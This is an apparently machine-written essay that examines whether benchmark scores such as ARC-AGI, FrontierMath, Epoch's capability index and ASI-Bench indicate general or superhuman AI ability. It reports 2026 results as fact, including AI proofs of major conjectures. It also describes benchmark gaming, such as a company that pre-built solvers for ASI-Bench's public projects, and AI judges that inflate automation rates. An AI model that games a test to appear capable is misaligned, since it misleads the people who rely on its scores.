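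GDPval covers a wider range of occupations, but Tech Trenches notes that its tasks are one-off assignments rather than jobs held for months. A person in such a job has to notice what needs doing, remember earlier decisions and deal with the consequences of mistakes. A high GDPval score would be better evidence about office work than a high ARC-AGI score, but it wouldn't show that a system could do the whole job.

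Economic statistics are even further removed from any test. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) tracks 12 possible signs that AI is transforming the economy, and as of May 2026, seven showed no evidence of transformation. This is weak evidence against the benchmarks because companies take time to adopt new tools and the strongest models came out after May.

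### Where scores have tracked real results

The case against benchmarks can be overstated, because high scores in mathematics have accompanied real discoveries. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and also helped prove a new result about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

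As in mathematics, success in a cybersecurity test is close to success in the work. A correct proof is valuable whoever wrote it, and an attack either gets into the system or doesn't. During the test on recent vulnerabilities, Astra discovered and used two that nobody had known about. The score on an animation test is harder to interpret, because the animation also has to satisfy a client.

There is also evidence that better models speed up AI research. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the figure is roughly right, models that did well on benchmarks also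 helped researchers build later models.

This evidence is partly circular, because METR measured the faster progress with benchmarks. METR warned that these benchmarks consist of easily checked tasks and might overstate the real improvement. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, but METR treated these informal answers as very weak evidence.

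A biased test can rank two models correctly and still overstate how much work they can do. The Center for AI Safety saw this when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of older models, then used it on newer ones. The judge ranked Opus 4.8 above GPT-5.5, as the human evaluators had, but it gave them automation rates of 18.8% and 17.9%, compared with 8.3% and 6.3% from the humans. One reason for the inflated rates is that checking the work properly requires skill with professional software. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have seen that it was a shapeless mess.

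Yet the judge ranked the models in almost the same order as humans did, with a correlation of 0.90. Its scores would have correctly shown whether AI was getting better at freelance work, but they would have been wrong by a factor of two or three about how much of that work AI could already do.

A score is also a better guide when people use the model in a set-up like the test's. OpenAI says its scores come from its research environment or its developer service, and that ChatGPT may give slightly different results because its instructions and tools differ. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety now runs models in the coding tools that developers use every day, with added access to graphical programs. The results should apply fairly well to a company that gives an agent similar software and up to 24 hours per project, but less well to someone who types a single request into a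 chatbot.

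## Does a result on one benchmark say anything about the others?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To explain this, psychologists propose a common factor, a hidden quantity that raises or lowers all of a person's scores together. If AI systems also have a common factor, a high ARC-AGI score is evidence of ability in coding and mathematics too.

### How closely benchmarks agree

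Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank models, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank every model identically and 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 for pairs of benchmarks overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts the ranking on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does.

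Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models. They may also exaggerate how much we can learn from one score, because nearly every ability has improved over time. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. If we already know that a model is new and comes from a leading company, we learn less from one more good score than a correlation of 0.73 suggests.

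### How to infer ability and difficulty together

Few models take all the same tests, so we can't just average their scores. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gets around this by placing test-takers and questions on one scale. The chance of a right answer depends on how far the person's ability exceeds the question's difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to AI models and whole benchmarks:

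*score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))*

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88% when it is two units above. It scores 27% at one unit below and 12% at two units below.

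Here is an invented example in which *a* is 1 for both tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested |
| B | 73% | 27% |
| C | not tested | 50% |

We set the easy test's difficulty at 0 as the starting point of the scale. Model A scored 50% on it, so A's capability is 0. B scored 73%, which puts B at 1. B scored only 27% on the hard test, so that test must be one unit above B, at 2. C scored 50% on the hard test, so C is also at 2. We can now compare A with C, although they never took the same test, and predict that C would score 88% on the easy one.

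Real results don't fit this neatly. Suppose a fourth model scored 73% on both tests. Its score on the easy test implies a value of 1, while its score on the hard test implies 3. A computer would look for the values that make the errors across all the results as small as possible, and the remaining errors would show that one number doesn't describe this model well.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

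Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. It explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

They also checked whether the capability numbers could predict METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes a human. The numbers explained 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, explained 75%, and the median for single benchmarks was 62%. Predictions from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were always worse than guessing the average. A single benchmark can therefore predict another measure poorly even when a combination of benchmarks predicts it well.

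Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The scale has no maximum, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Time horizons have since become one of the index's inputs, so repeating that comparison now would be partly circular.

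The method gives poor estimates of how difficult a new, very hard test is when every model scores close to zero on it. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for such tests are probably too high. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any information.

The spacing of the index's scale may also be uneven. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking two models than for measuring the gap between them.

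### Why do the scores rise together?

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham looked for the patterns that account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One pattern, in which a model does better or worse on everything, accounted for about half of the variation. Models that fit the next pattern, which was only borderline significant, were good at operating computers and other agentic tasks but bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fit it best were all Anthropic's Claude models.

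Burnham describes two possible reasons why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, so improving it raises scores across benchmarks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes Claude's results as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product.

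In a deep world, a model that suddenly learns to play ARC-AGI's unfamiliar games has probably improved at other work too. In a contingent world, its developer may only have found a way to train it for games. Other scores might still rise at the same time, but only because the developer had worked on those improvements separately.

Model size is another possible explanation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that when researchers apply the statistics of human intelligence tests to language models, the "general ability" they find often reflects little more than the number of parameters. The usual alternative is to predict scores from scaling laws, but this ignores measurement error and so fits the quirks of particular benchmarks too closely.

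Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores, with an allowance for error. This can explain why larger models do better on everything without assuming a single general ability. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the combined model fitted the data better than the intelligence-test approach once the comparison accounted for complexity, and it predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach.

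Applying this to the leading commercial models would be difficult because companies such as OpenAI don't publish how large their models are. But Kearns's result suggests why a score can be informative for one kind of system and misleading for another. A large language model that does well on ARC-AGI-1 will probably do well on many other tests, whereas Cognizant's tiny network, which can't read a sentence, scored 76% on the same benchmark.

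### Does ARC-AGI-3 follow the common factor?

The index includes ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3, so we can compare ARC-AGI-3 with the index without circularity. The table does this for seven models tested with the official harness. Most of the index values come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September. Astra's comes from Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). The expected scores are rough estimates made by drawing Ho and colleagues' curve through the first and last models.

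| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch index | Expected ARC-AGI-3 score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | – | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 0.7% | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 2.3% | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 5.9% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 7.2% | 30.2% |
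| GPT-6 Astra | September | 169 | – | 62.7% |

The index and ARC-AGI-3 rank these seven models similarly, with a correlation of 0.82. Their release order predicts the ARC-AGI-3 ranking slightly better, with a correlation of 0.89. Seven models are too few for that difference to mean much, but they provide no evidence that the index is a better predictor than release order.

Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, close to the 6% or so that this curve predicts for a model at its level, because the test was still very hard for every model at that level. The score surprised OpenAI because Sol had already solved open problems in mathematics, but percentages on two tests can differ enormously even when the same models do best on both.

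The two tasks also require different skills. A mathematician can write down an open problem in full, and the model's training data contains much of what is needed to solve it. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model has to discover the goal and remember what it has tried, and the official harness made remembering harder for Sol.

Opus 5 is the exception. Its index value is almost the same as Sol's, but its ARC-AGI-3 score is nearly four times as high. Even the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for Opus 5 corresponds to an expected ARC-AGI-3 score of only 22%. Perhaps the official harness suited Opus 5 better.

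The expected scores are very uncertain. Sol's interval on the index corresponds to scores from 2% to 20% on ARC-AGI-3, so the curve would have been little use for predicting its score.

### Two indices disagree about Astra

When Astra came out, it ranked clearly first on Epoch AI's index with 169 points, eight more than Sol. The index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so that lead equals about seven months of progress. But the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, in a launch note quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, gave Astra and Sol the same score on its Intelligence Index, 61 points, five fewer than Claude Fable 5.1.

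Artificial Analysis combines its tests in a weighted average, so a loss on one can cancel a gain on another. Astra improved in some areas, but Pixel Magazine reports that it did worse on customer support for a bank, scientific coding, reasoning over long texts and Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. Epoch AI's formula uses each test's estimated difficulty instead of a fixed weight. A strong result on a hard test can raise a model's score considerably, while a test that all the top models have nearly mastered has little effect on their ranking.

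Epoch AI also had incomplete results for Astra. Its formula can estimate a model's capability from a few tests, but the estimate may then depend on which tests were used. According to Pixel Magazine, Astra was strongest in mathematics, knowledge and puzzles, while Fable 5.1 led on nearly all the coding tests. Epoch AI had only one coding result for Astra, from a run at medium reasoning effort. More coding results might have narrowed Astra's lead.

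Artificial Analysis soon changed its verdict. On 4 September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, which the best models had saturated, added a test of long office projects and another on professional documents, and corrected some of its grading (Artificial Analysis, 2026). After these changes, Astra was four points ahead of Sol. The next version replaced the banking test with a broader test of business workflows and introduced a harder version of Terminal-Bench, in which models complete technical tasks by typing commands. By 9 September, Astra had 53 points and Sol 47, and Astra was tied for first place with Fable 5.1.

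Two tests account for most of that six-point gap. Astra scored 19 percentage points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench, which has a 10% weight, and this added 1.9 points to the gap. Astra's hallucination rate was 41 percentage points lower, and that measure's 5% weight added another two points. Most of the gap would matter little to a buyer who isn't interested in either test.

So Astra went from level with its predecessor to clearly ahead of it in about a week, although the model hadn't changed. The revisions sensibly made the index harder and increased the share of private tests. But the earlier result meant only that Astra was no better than its predecessor on one particular mix of tasks.

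### A profile instead of a total

A total score can also hide large differences between one model's scores in different areas. The current Artificial Analysis index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. The total would mislead someone choosing a model for a laboratory.

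*A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-5 at 57% overall and also scores it on each of ten broad abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues took from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and the overall score is their sum.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
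| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The profile shows large gains between these two models in reasoning, mathematics and hearing, but none in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. GPT-5 still scored zero for storing new memories. The Epoch index rose by 24 points between the same models, but it could not show how uneven the improvement was. A common factor calculated from a set of benchmarks can keep rising while an ability stays at zero, if few of those benchmarks test that ability.

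ARC-AGI puzzles mainly test on-the-spot reasoning, which makes up a tenth of the total score. Even a perfect result in that category would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60.

Adding up the abilities has a drawback, though, because strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in memory storage would score 90%, even though it could never become familiar with a new job. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for the balance between abilities. The choice of formula matters. Multiplying GPT-5's ten results together and taking the tenth root, instead of averaging them, would lower its score from 57% to zero because of its single zero for memory storage.

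Weighting the categories equally is also a choice, and nothing in the theory shows that speed matters as much to general intelligence as reasoning does. It is also unclear whether categories derived from people are right for machines. Kearns points out that human populations have nothing like scaling laws, under which adding parameters, data and computation predictably improves performance. Two abilities that vary separately among people might improve together in language models, and a single human ability might be several in a machine.

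## Can a benchmark tell superintelligence from human-level ability?

If ordinary people can solve every task in a benchmark, a system with human-level ability and one far above it will both get full marks. The formula that Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores shows how quickly differences disappear near this ceiling. In the formula's simplest form, a system whose capability is five units above the difficulty of a 100-question test should miss about 0.7 questions. Doubling that lead to ten units reduces the expected misses to about 0.005, a change too small to detect from the results.

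People can solve all of ARC-AGI-3's environments, so once a system can too, only the number of moves can separate it from other systems. But the scoring rule caps the score for each level at 115%. Because the rule squares the ratio of the human baseline's moves to the system's, a system reaches the cap with only about 7% fewer moves than the baseline. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many moves as the baseline, far fewer than it needed to reach the cap. Removing the cap would help only a little, because no player can beat a level's shortest solution.

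Speed and cost have no such limit, but they are harder to interpret. ARC Prize calculated that the energy a tester's brain used would cost 0.067 cents per game as electricity. Astra's best run cost about 500,000 times that amount, but only about 27 times the tester's pay. Doing the same work faster or more cheaply also doesn't show that a system can do work people can't.

### Problems written for experts

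A more obvious solution is to use harder questions. Epoch AI's FrontierMath has four tiers of original mathematics problems. They range from advanced undergraduate to research level, and most have a final answer that a computer can check, according to systems-analysis.ru.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, AI still had trouble with high school mathematics in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 it was solving problems meant only for top human experts. Progress still seemed to have a limit then. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs of GPT-5 and other models of that period. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, and Epoch AI thought more attempts would probably not raise the total above 70%.

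By September 2026, single models were doing much better than that on Tier 4, the hardest tier. OpenAI listed scores for five models, ranging from 73.2% for Claude Opus 5 to 97.6% for Astra. Four of the five scores match a whole number of correct answers out of 41, and on a 41-problem test Astra would have missed only one. Tier 4 therefore has almost no room left to measure further progress.

A near-perfect score on Tier 4 is more impressive than one on ARC-AGI-3, because Tier 4's problems need specialist knowledge from different fields and probably no single mathematician could solve them all. Tier 4 can therefore measure higher ability than ARC-AGI-3 can, but only up to what the problem writers could solve between them, since people already know the answer to every problem.

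### Problems nobody had solved

Epoch AI then turned to unsolved problems. It already had a collection of them, which mathematicians help sort by significance, according to its *About FrontierMath* (2026). But answers to unsolved problems are hard to check. A computer program checks the answers in that collection, which works only for concrete objects, such as graphs or polynomials. Most open problems require a general proof instead.

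*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore requires models to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing problems posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of these conjectures that were still unsolved in August 2026. He selected conjectures whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

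Five models each had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture without human help, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. At Astra's 3% success rate and $300 per attempt, each solution cost about $10,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all of these, it solved five of the conjectures:

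| Erdős problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total bill was over $220,000, most of it for failed attempts. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none.

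Problem 1 dates from 1931 and concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The question is how small the largest number can be in a set of *n* numbers. Doubling each time makes it half of 2ⁿ, and mathematicians had found sets that lowered it to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, but Astra proved that it can fall below any fraction, however small, if the set is large enough.

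The 3% score soon became a poor guide to what AI could do with more resources. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Those solutions don't count as benchmark scores because OpenAI didn't work under the benchmark's budget.

A test like this has a much higher ceiling than FrontierMath. A system that solved all 68 would have done something that generations of mathematicians could not. But an excellent mathematician with three days would almost certainly score zero, as would a schoolchild, so the zeros for the other four models don't show how far they were from expert level. The test also becomes less useful as people and AI systems publish solutions, which may enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI can drop solved problems for those models, but this leaves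 a smaller test.

### Research with less and less guidance

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to cover research in general, not only mathematics, with *ASI-Bench* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). The test has 60 projects from 11 fields, including chemistry, medicine, astronomy and robotics. More than 40 experts spent over 31,000 hours building it.

Agents attempt each project at four levels of guidance. In one project, the agent predicts how a physical system changes over space and time. At the first level, it receives the equation, the numerical method and the steps for solving it. At the second, it is told only what kind of equation and method to use. At the third, it has just the data and the goal. The fourth level adds plausible but irrelevant information. The data, the required output and the scoring are the same at every level.

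The table shows scores out of 100, giving the average across 18 combinations of model and harness and the results for the best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol at its "ultra" setting.

| Guidance | Average | GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.91 | 71.78 |
| Method only | 29.10 | 49.57 |
| Goal and data | 26.62 | 51.60 |
| Goal, data and distractions | 26.99 | 50.41 |

Nearly all of the drop comes from removing the detailed procedure. Removing the method's name too lowers the average score by only another 2.5 points. Sol scored slightly higher without the name, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agents struggle mainly to turn a method into a working procedure, rather than to choose the method.

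It is less clear that the test can detect superintelligence. The published results compare AI agents only with each other, so we don't know how a human scientist would score. Full marks would show that a system could reproduce good research in 11 fields, which no single scientist could do. But each project has a reference solution that the experts checked in advance, so the test could not show whether a system can do far better research than its examiners.

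### A laptop program that beat every model

In November 2026, the Swedish company Unizen AI announced that its software had scored 79.86 on ASI-Bench, compared with 55.84 overall for Sol at "ultra". The software used no language model during the test. It ran on a laptop for an estimated 20 cents, while Sol's run cost about $1,550. The software's score was almost identical at all four levels of guidance because it doesn't read the guidance.

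Unizen AI had built a separate solver for each of the 60 projects in advance. It scored its own results with the benchmark's public scoring software, on a public version of the projects whose reference answers anyone can look up. It declined to submit results for the private version, citing its intellectual property.

This result exposes a weakness in the test and is not evidence that the software is intelligent. ASI-Bench is supposed to measure whether a system can choose a method and work out a procedure, but Unizen AI's developers had done that work before the test began, with help from frontier AI models. The scoring depends on the output, so it can't show who did this work or when. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence applies here too, since the developers had built the skill for these 60 projects into the software.

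An ASI-Bench score is therefore evidence of independent research only if the system first encounters the projects during the test. That was probably true of most of the agents in the August paper, but it will be harder to assume for later models, because developers can train on the published projects and answers. Keeping one version private prevents a system from copying the answers. But Unizen AI calls the private version "seed42", which suggests that it contains the same projects with newly generated data, and a solver built for a project might also handle the new data. A reliable test would need projects that nobody outside the team had seen.

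### Discoveries outside benchmarks

Mathematical discoveries are better evidence of superhuman ability than any of these scores, because there was no answer to copy. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. In August, OpenAI announced Astra's solutions to ten open problems, with Lean proofs (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Alpöge and Claude later proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Faisal mentions the proof among the year's results.

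Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes several more results from November. OpenAI and Anthropic separately proved a 1979 conjecture that some mathematical expressions are easy to define but cannot be calculated efficiently. OpenAI also found how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two grids of numbers must grow as the grids get larger, a question open since 1969. Many of these proofs rely on the same new mathematical framework, so the AI systems seem to be developing general tools as well as solving individual problems.

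AI systems have solved mathematical problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Luck can't easily explain this, especially when two companies independently prove the same conjecture. In that sense, AI's mathematical ability is already superhuman.

The announcements leave out how often AI fails. Adamczewski and Bloom draw on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who pointed out that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Companies also rarely disclose the cost or how much people helped. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI didn't say how many. Claude Fable 5 shows why the failures matter. It helped refute the Jacobian conjecture in July, yet it solved none of the 68 Erdős problems under controlled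 conditions.

The successes still count despite the failures, since human mathematicians also fail at most of the famous problems they try. But the failures affect how much we should expect from the next attempt and what it will cost.

A more serious problem with inferring superintelligence from mathematical results is that they are unusually easy to check. A computer can confirm a Lean proof in seconds or hours, so a developer can generate a huge number of attempts, keep the correct ones and train the model on them. A developer can't check business plans or history books this way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to verify. The Remote Labor Index also suggests this, since Fable 5 completed few of the index's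 freelance projects to a client's standard.

Even in mathematics, solving problems is only part of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the right statement to prove is often much harder than proving it. In the Erdős test, people had supplied all the statements.

Superhuman ability in one field is not superintelligence. Deep Blue was better than anyone at chess and could do nothing else. The recent discoveries are stronger evidence of superintelligence than Deep Blue's chess was, because many came from models that also write software and answer medical questions. But they establish superhuman ability only in mathematics and closely related fields.

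### Does AI speed up AI research?

The usual argument for expecting superintelligence starts with AI becoming very good at AI research, even if it isn't yet superhuman in every field. It could then help build a better AI, which would be better still at AI research. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, AI could pass human level in other fields too. The argument fails if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, or if research has to wait for more computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company aims to build an automated AI researcher safely.

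One way to measure AI's contribution is to time people on a research task. This largely avoids the ceiling problem, because the measured speedup can keep rising as models improve. But a large gain on one task doesn't speed up research as a whole by the same amount. In METR's pilot study, people with Claude Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast as people with an older model. If such tasks take half of a project's time, the whole project goes only about 1.3 times as fast.

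Another approach is to check whether discovery has sped up. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined how quickly people and AI had been finding more efficient algorithms for seven problems, including image recognition, file compression, chess and the training of a small language model. As of August 2026, none showed a clear acceleration like those in mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities, even though AI had contributed to two of the seven records. That counts against the idea that AI was already making every kind of technical research much faster.

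Part of that finding is out of date. One of the seven records was for matrix multiplication, where the number of steps grows as a power of the size of the matrices. After decades of work, mathematicians had lowered that power from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI has since shown that the lowest possible power is exactly 2.25, a large improvement. This might not make AI training any faster, because according to Root.cz the practical benefit depends on how well the method runs on real hardware.

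AI's contribution to research output is also hard to separate from the effects of changes in computing power. OpenAI restricted Astra in August after tests suggested that it might have advanced hacking abilities. The following week, the processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by about 59%, while those assigned to other models rose by about 17%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Someone comparing research output before and after such a shift could easily mistake its effects for a change in how much AI was helping. METR's study of Anthropic attributed most of a recent acceleration to AI, but its findings were also very uncertain.

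There is some evidence that better models speed up particular AI research tasks. The argument for superintelligence depends on how much they speed up the whole research process, which is still unclear.

### What ARC-AGI-4 is meant to test

The ARC Prize Foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4, the successor to ARC-AGI-3, in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that the new benchmark will focus on the "invention gap", with tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. In September, ARC Prize had written that it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself or its successors.

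Testing invention would address a limitation of ARC-AGI-3, where every game has fixed rules and a goal that its designer chose. But invention is hard to combine with the earlier versions' principle that ordinary people can solve every task. If ARC Prize keeps that principle, ARC-AGI-4 will have the same ceiling as its predecessors. Otherwise, the benchmark will need another human baseline, perhaps the best work of experts.

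Scoring will be difficult too. An answer key can't contain an idea nobody has had yet, so the test would have to check whether an idea works, as Lean does for proofs. That would again favour problems with easily checked solutions. To rank systems that are better than people, the test would also need a score with no fixed maximum, so that a better invention always scores higher.

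## What did people conclude from these results, and how did their conclusions fare?

People drew conclusions about AGI from each ARC-AGI result, and many of those conclusions can now be checked. Commentators who had good grounds for denying that a system was AGI often also concluded that AGI was far away, which the same evidence did not show. One clear failure at something ordinary people can learn may be enough to establish that an existing system is not AGI, but how far away AGI is depends on how quickly developers will fix such failures.

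### o3 passes ARC-AGI-1

In 2024, Chollet thought the AI industry was on the wrong path and said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this remark as a criticism of the enthusiasm for large language models.

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 preview passed ARC-AGI-1. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). He pointed out that OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. At that pace, they would have needed another 64 years to reach 85%. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," he wrote, but he did not call the model AGI.

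Both parts of that judgement held up. Language models kept improving at his puzzles much faster than they had before o3. The version of o3 that OpenAI released four months later scored only about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so it couldn't pick up every skill that people can.

The economist Tyler Cowen went further and said in April 2025 that the released o3 was AGI. A day later, he added that he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it that. The ARC-AGI-2 score shows he was wrong if he meant AGI in ARC Prize's sense, but not necessarily if he meant something looser. Calling o3 AGI also isn't a prediction about future AI, so later results can't show whether he was right.

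### o3 fails ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize published o3's ARC-AGI-2 score on 22 April 2025. Soon afterwards, a sceptic argued in an online forum that the score was clear evidence that the leading models had far less general intelligence than people, who averaged about 60% on the test. The sceptic had also tried to play hangman with o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The model said that its secret word contained no B, then revealed that the word was "butterfly". The sceptic added that failing ARC-AGI-2 showed that a system was not AGI, but that passing wouldn't be enough to show that it was.

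Under ARC Prize's definition, the sceptic was right about o3. But the sceptic also wrote that frontier models were not close to AGI, that they would probably be only somewhat better in two years, and that there was no reason to expect AGI within five. The post recommended the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best guide to progress the sceptic knew of. Less than 14 months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 89.2% on that benchmark, so by that measure the models had improved far more than the sceptic predicted.

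Others in the debate saw the weakness in the argument at the time. One pointed out that ARC Prize had chosen puzzles that existing models failed, so we could learn little from low scores in the first few weeks. Another suggested that models might jump to very high scores within a generation or two, as they had on many other benchmarks. The sceptical side had listed seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini, with scores of 0% (two had scored around 1%), and called this a flat line. But if a test is too hard for all seven models, their scores will be flat even if each model is much better than the one before.

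The post also predicted that at least one attention-grabbing forecast of very near-term AGI would expire before anyone solved ARC-AGI-2. It didn't say whose forecast, so one overconfident person with an early deadline would have made the prediction true. That would be little evidence about whether AGI is near, because the earliest dates can be wrong even if slightly later ones are right.

A related post predicted that on 1 January 2030 AGI would neither exist nor be imminent, which can't be checked until then. The prediction relied on ARC-AGI-2 scores, surveys of experts, the small effect of AI on productivity and the mistakes that chatbots made in everyday use. The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores removes the first of those reasons but doesn't settle whether the others hold.

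### Below 1% on ARC-AGI-3

The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reported Chollet's view that the era of simply making models bigger was over. Chollet made a narrower claim in his conference talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025): "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a result that was easy to interpret as a limit of language models.

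But Chollet did not expect the scores to stay that low. In a February post that a Hacker News commenter found, he wrote that he expected models to saturate the benchmark in "about one year", and that scores would rise fast if the big companies targeted it directly. According to Semafor, he said at the launch in March that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Semafor suggested that the benchmark could serve as an early warning.

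These two statements are in tension, because if companies raise their scores by preparing for the test, rapid improvement may mostly reflect preparation. An article from the launch, excerpted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, describes how this had worked on ARC-AGI-2 and quotes the phrase "preemptive brute forcing" for trying to guess every possible task in advance. Chollet expected the same to happen with ARC-AGI-3, though he thought it would be harder and more expensive. So his forecast that scores would rise rapidly was not by itself a forecast of rapid progress towards AGI.

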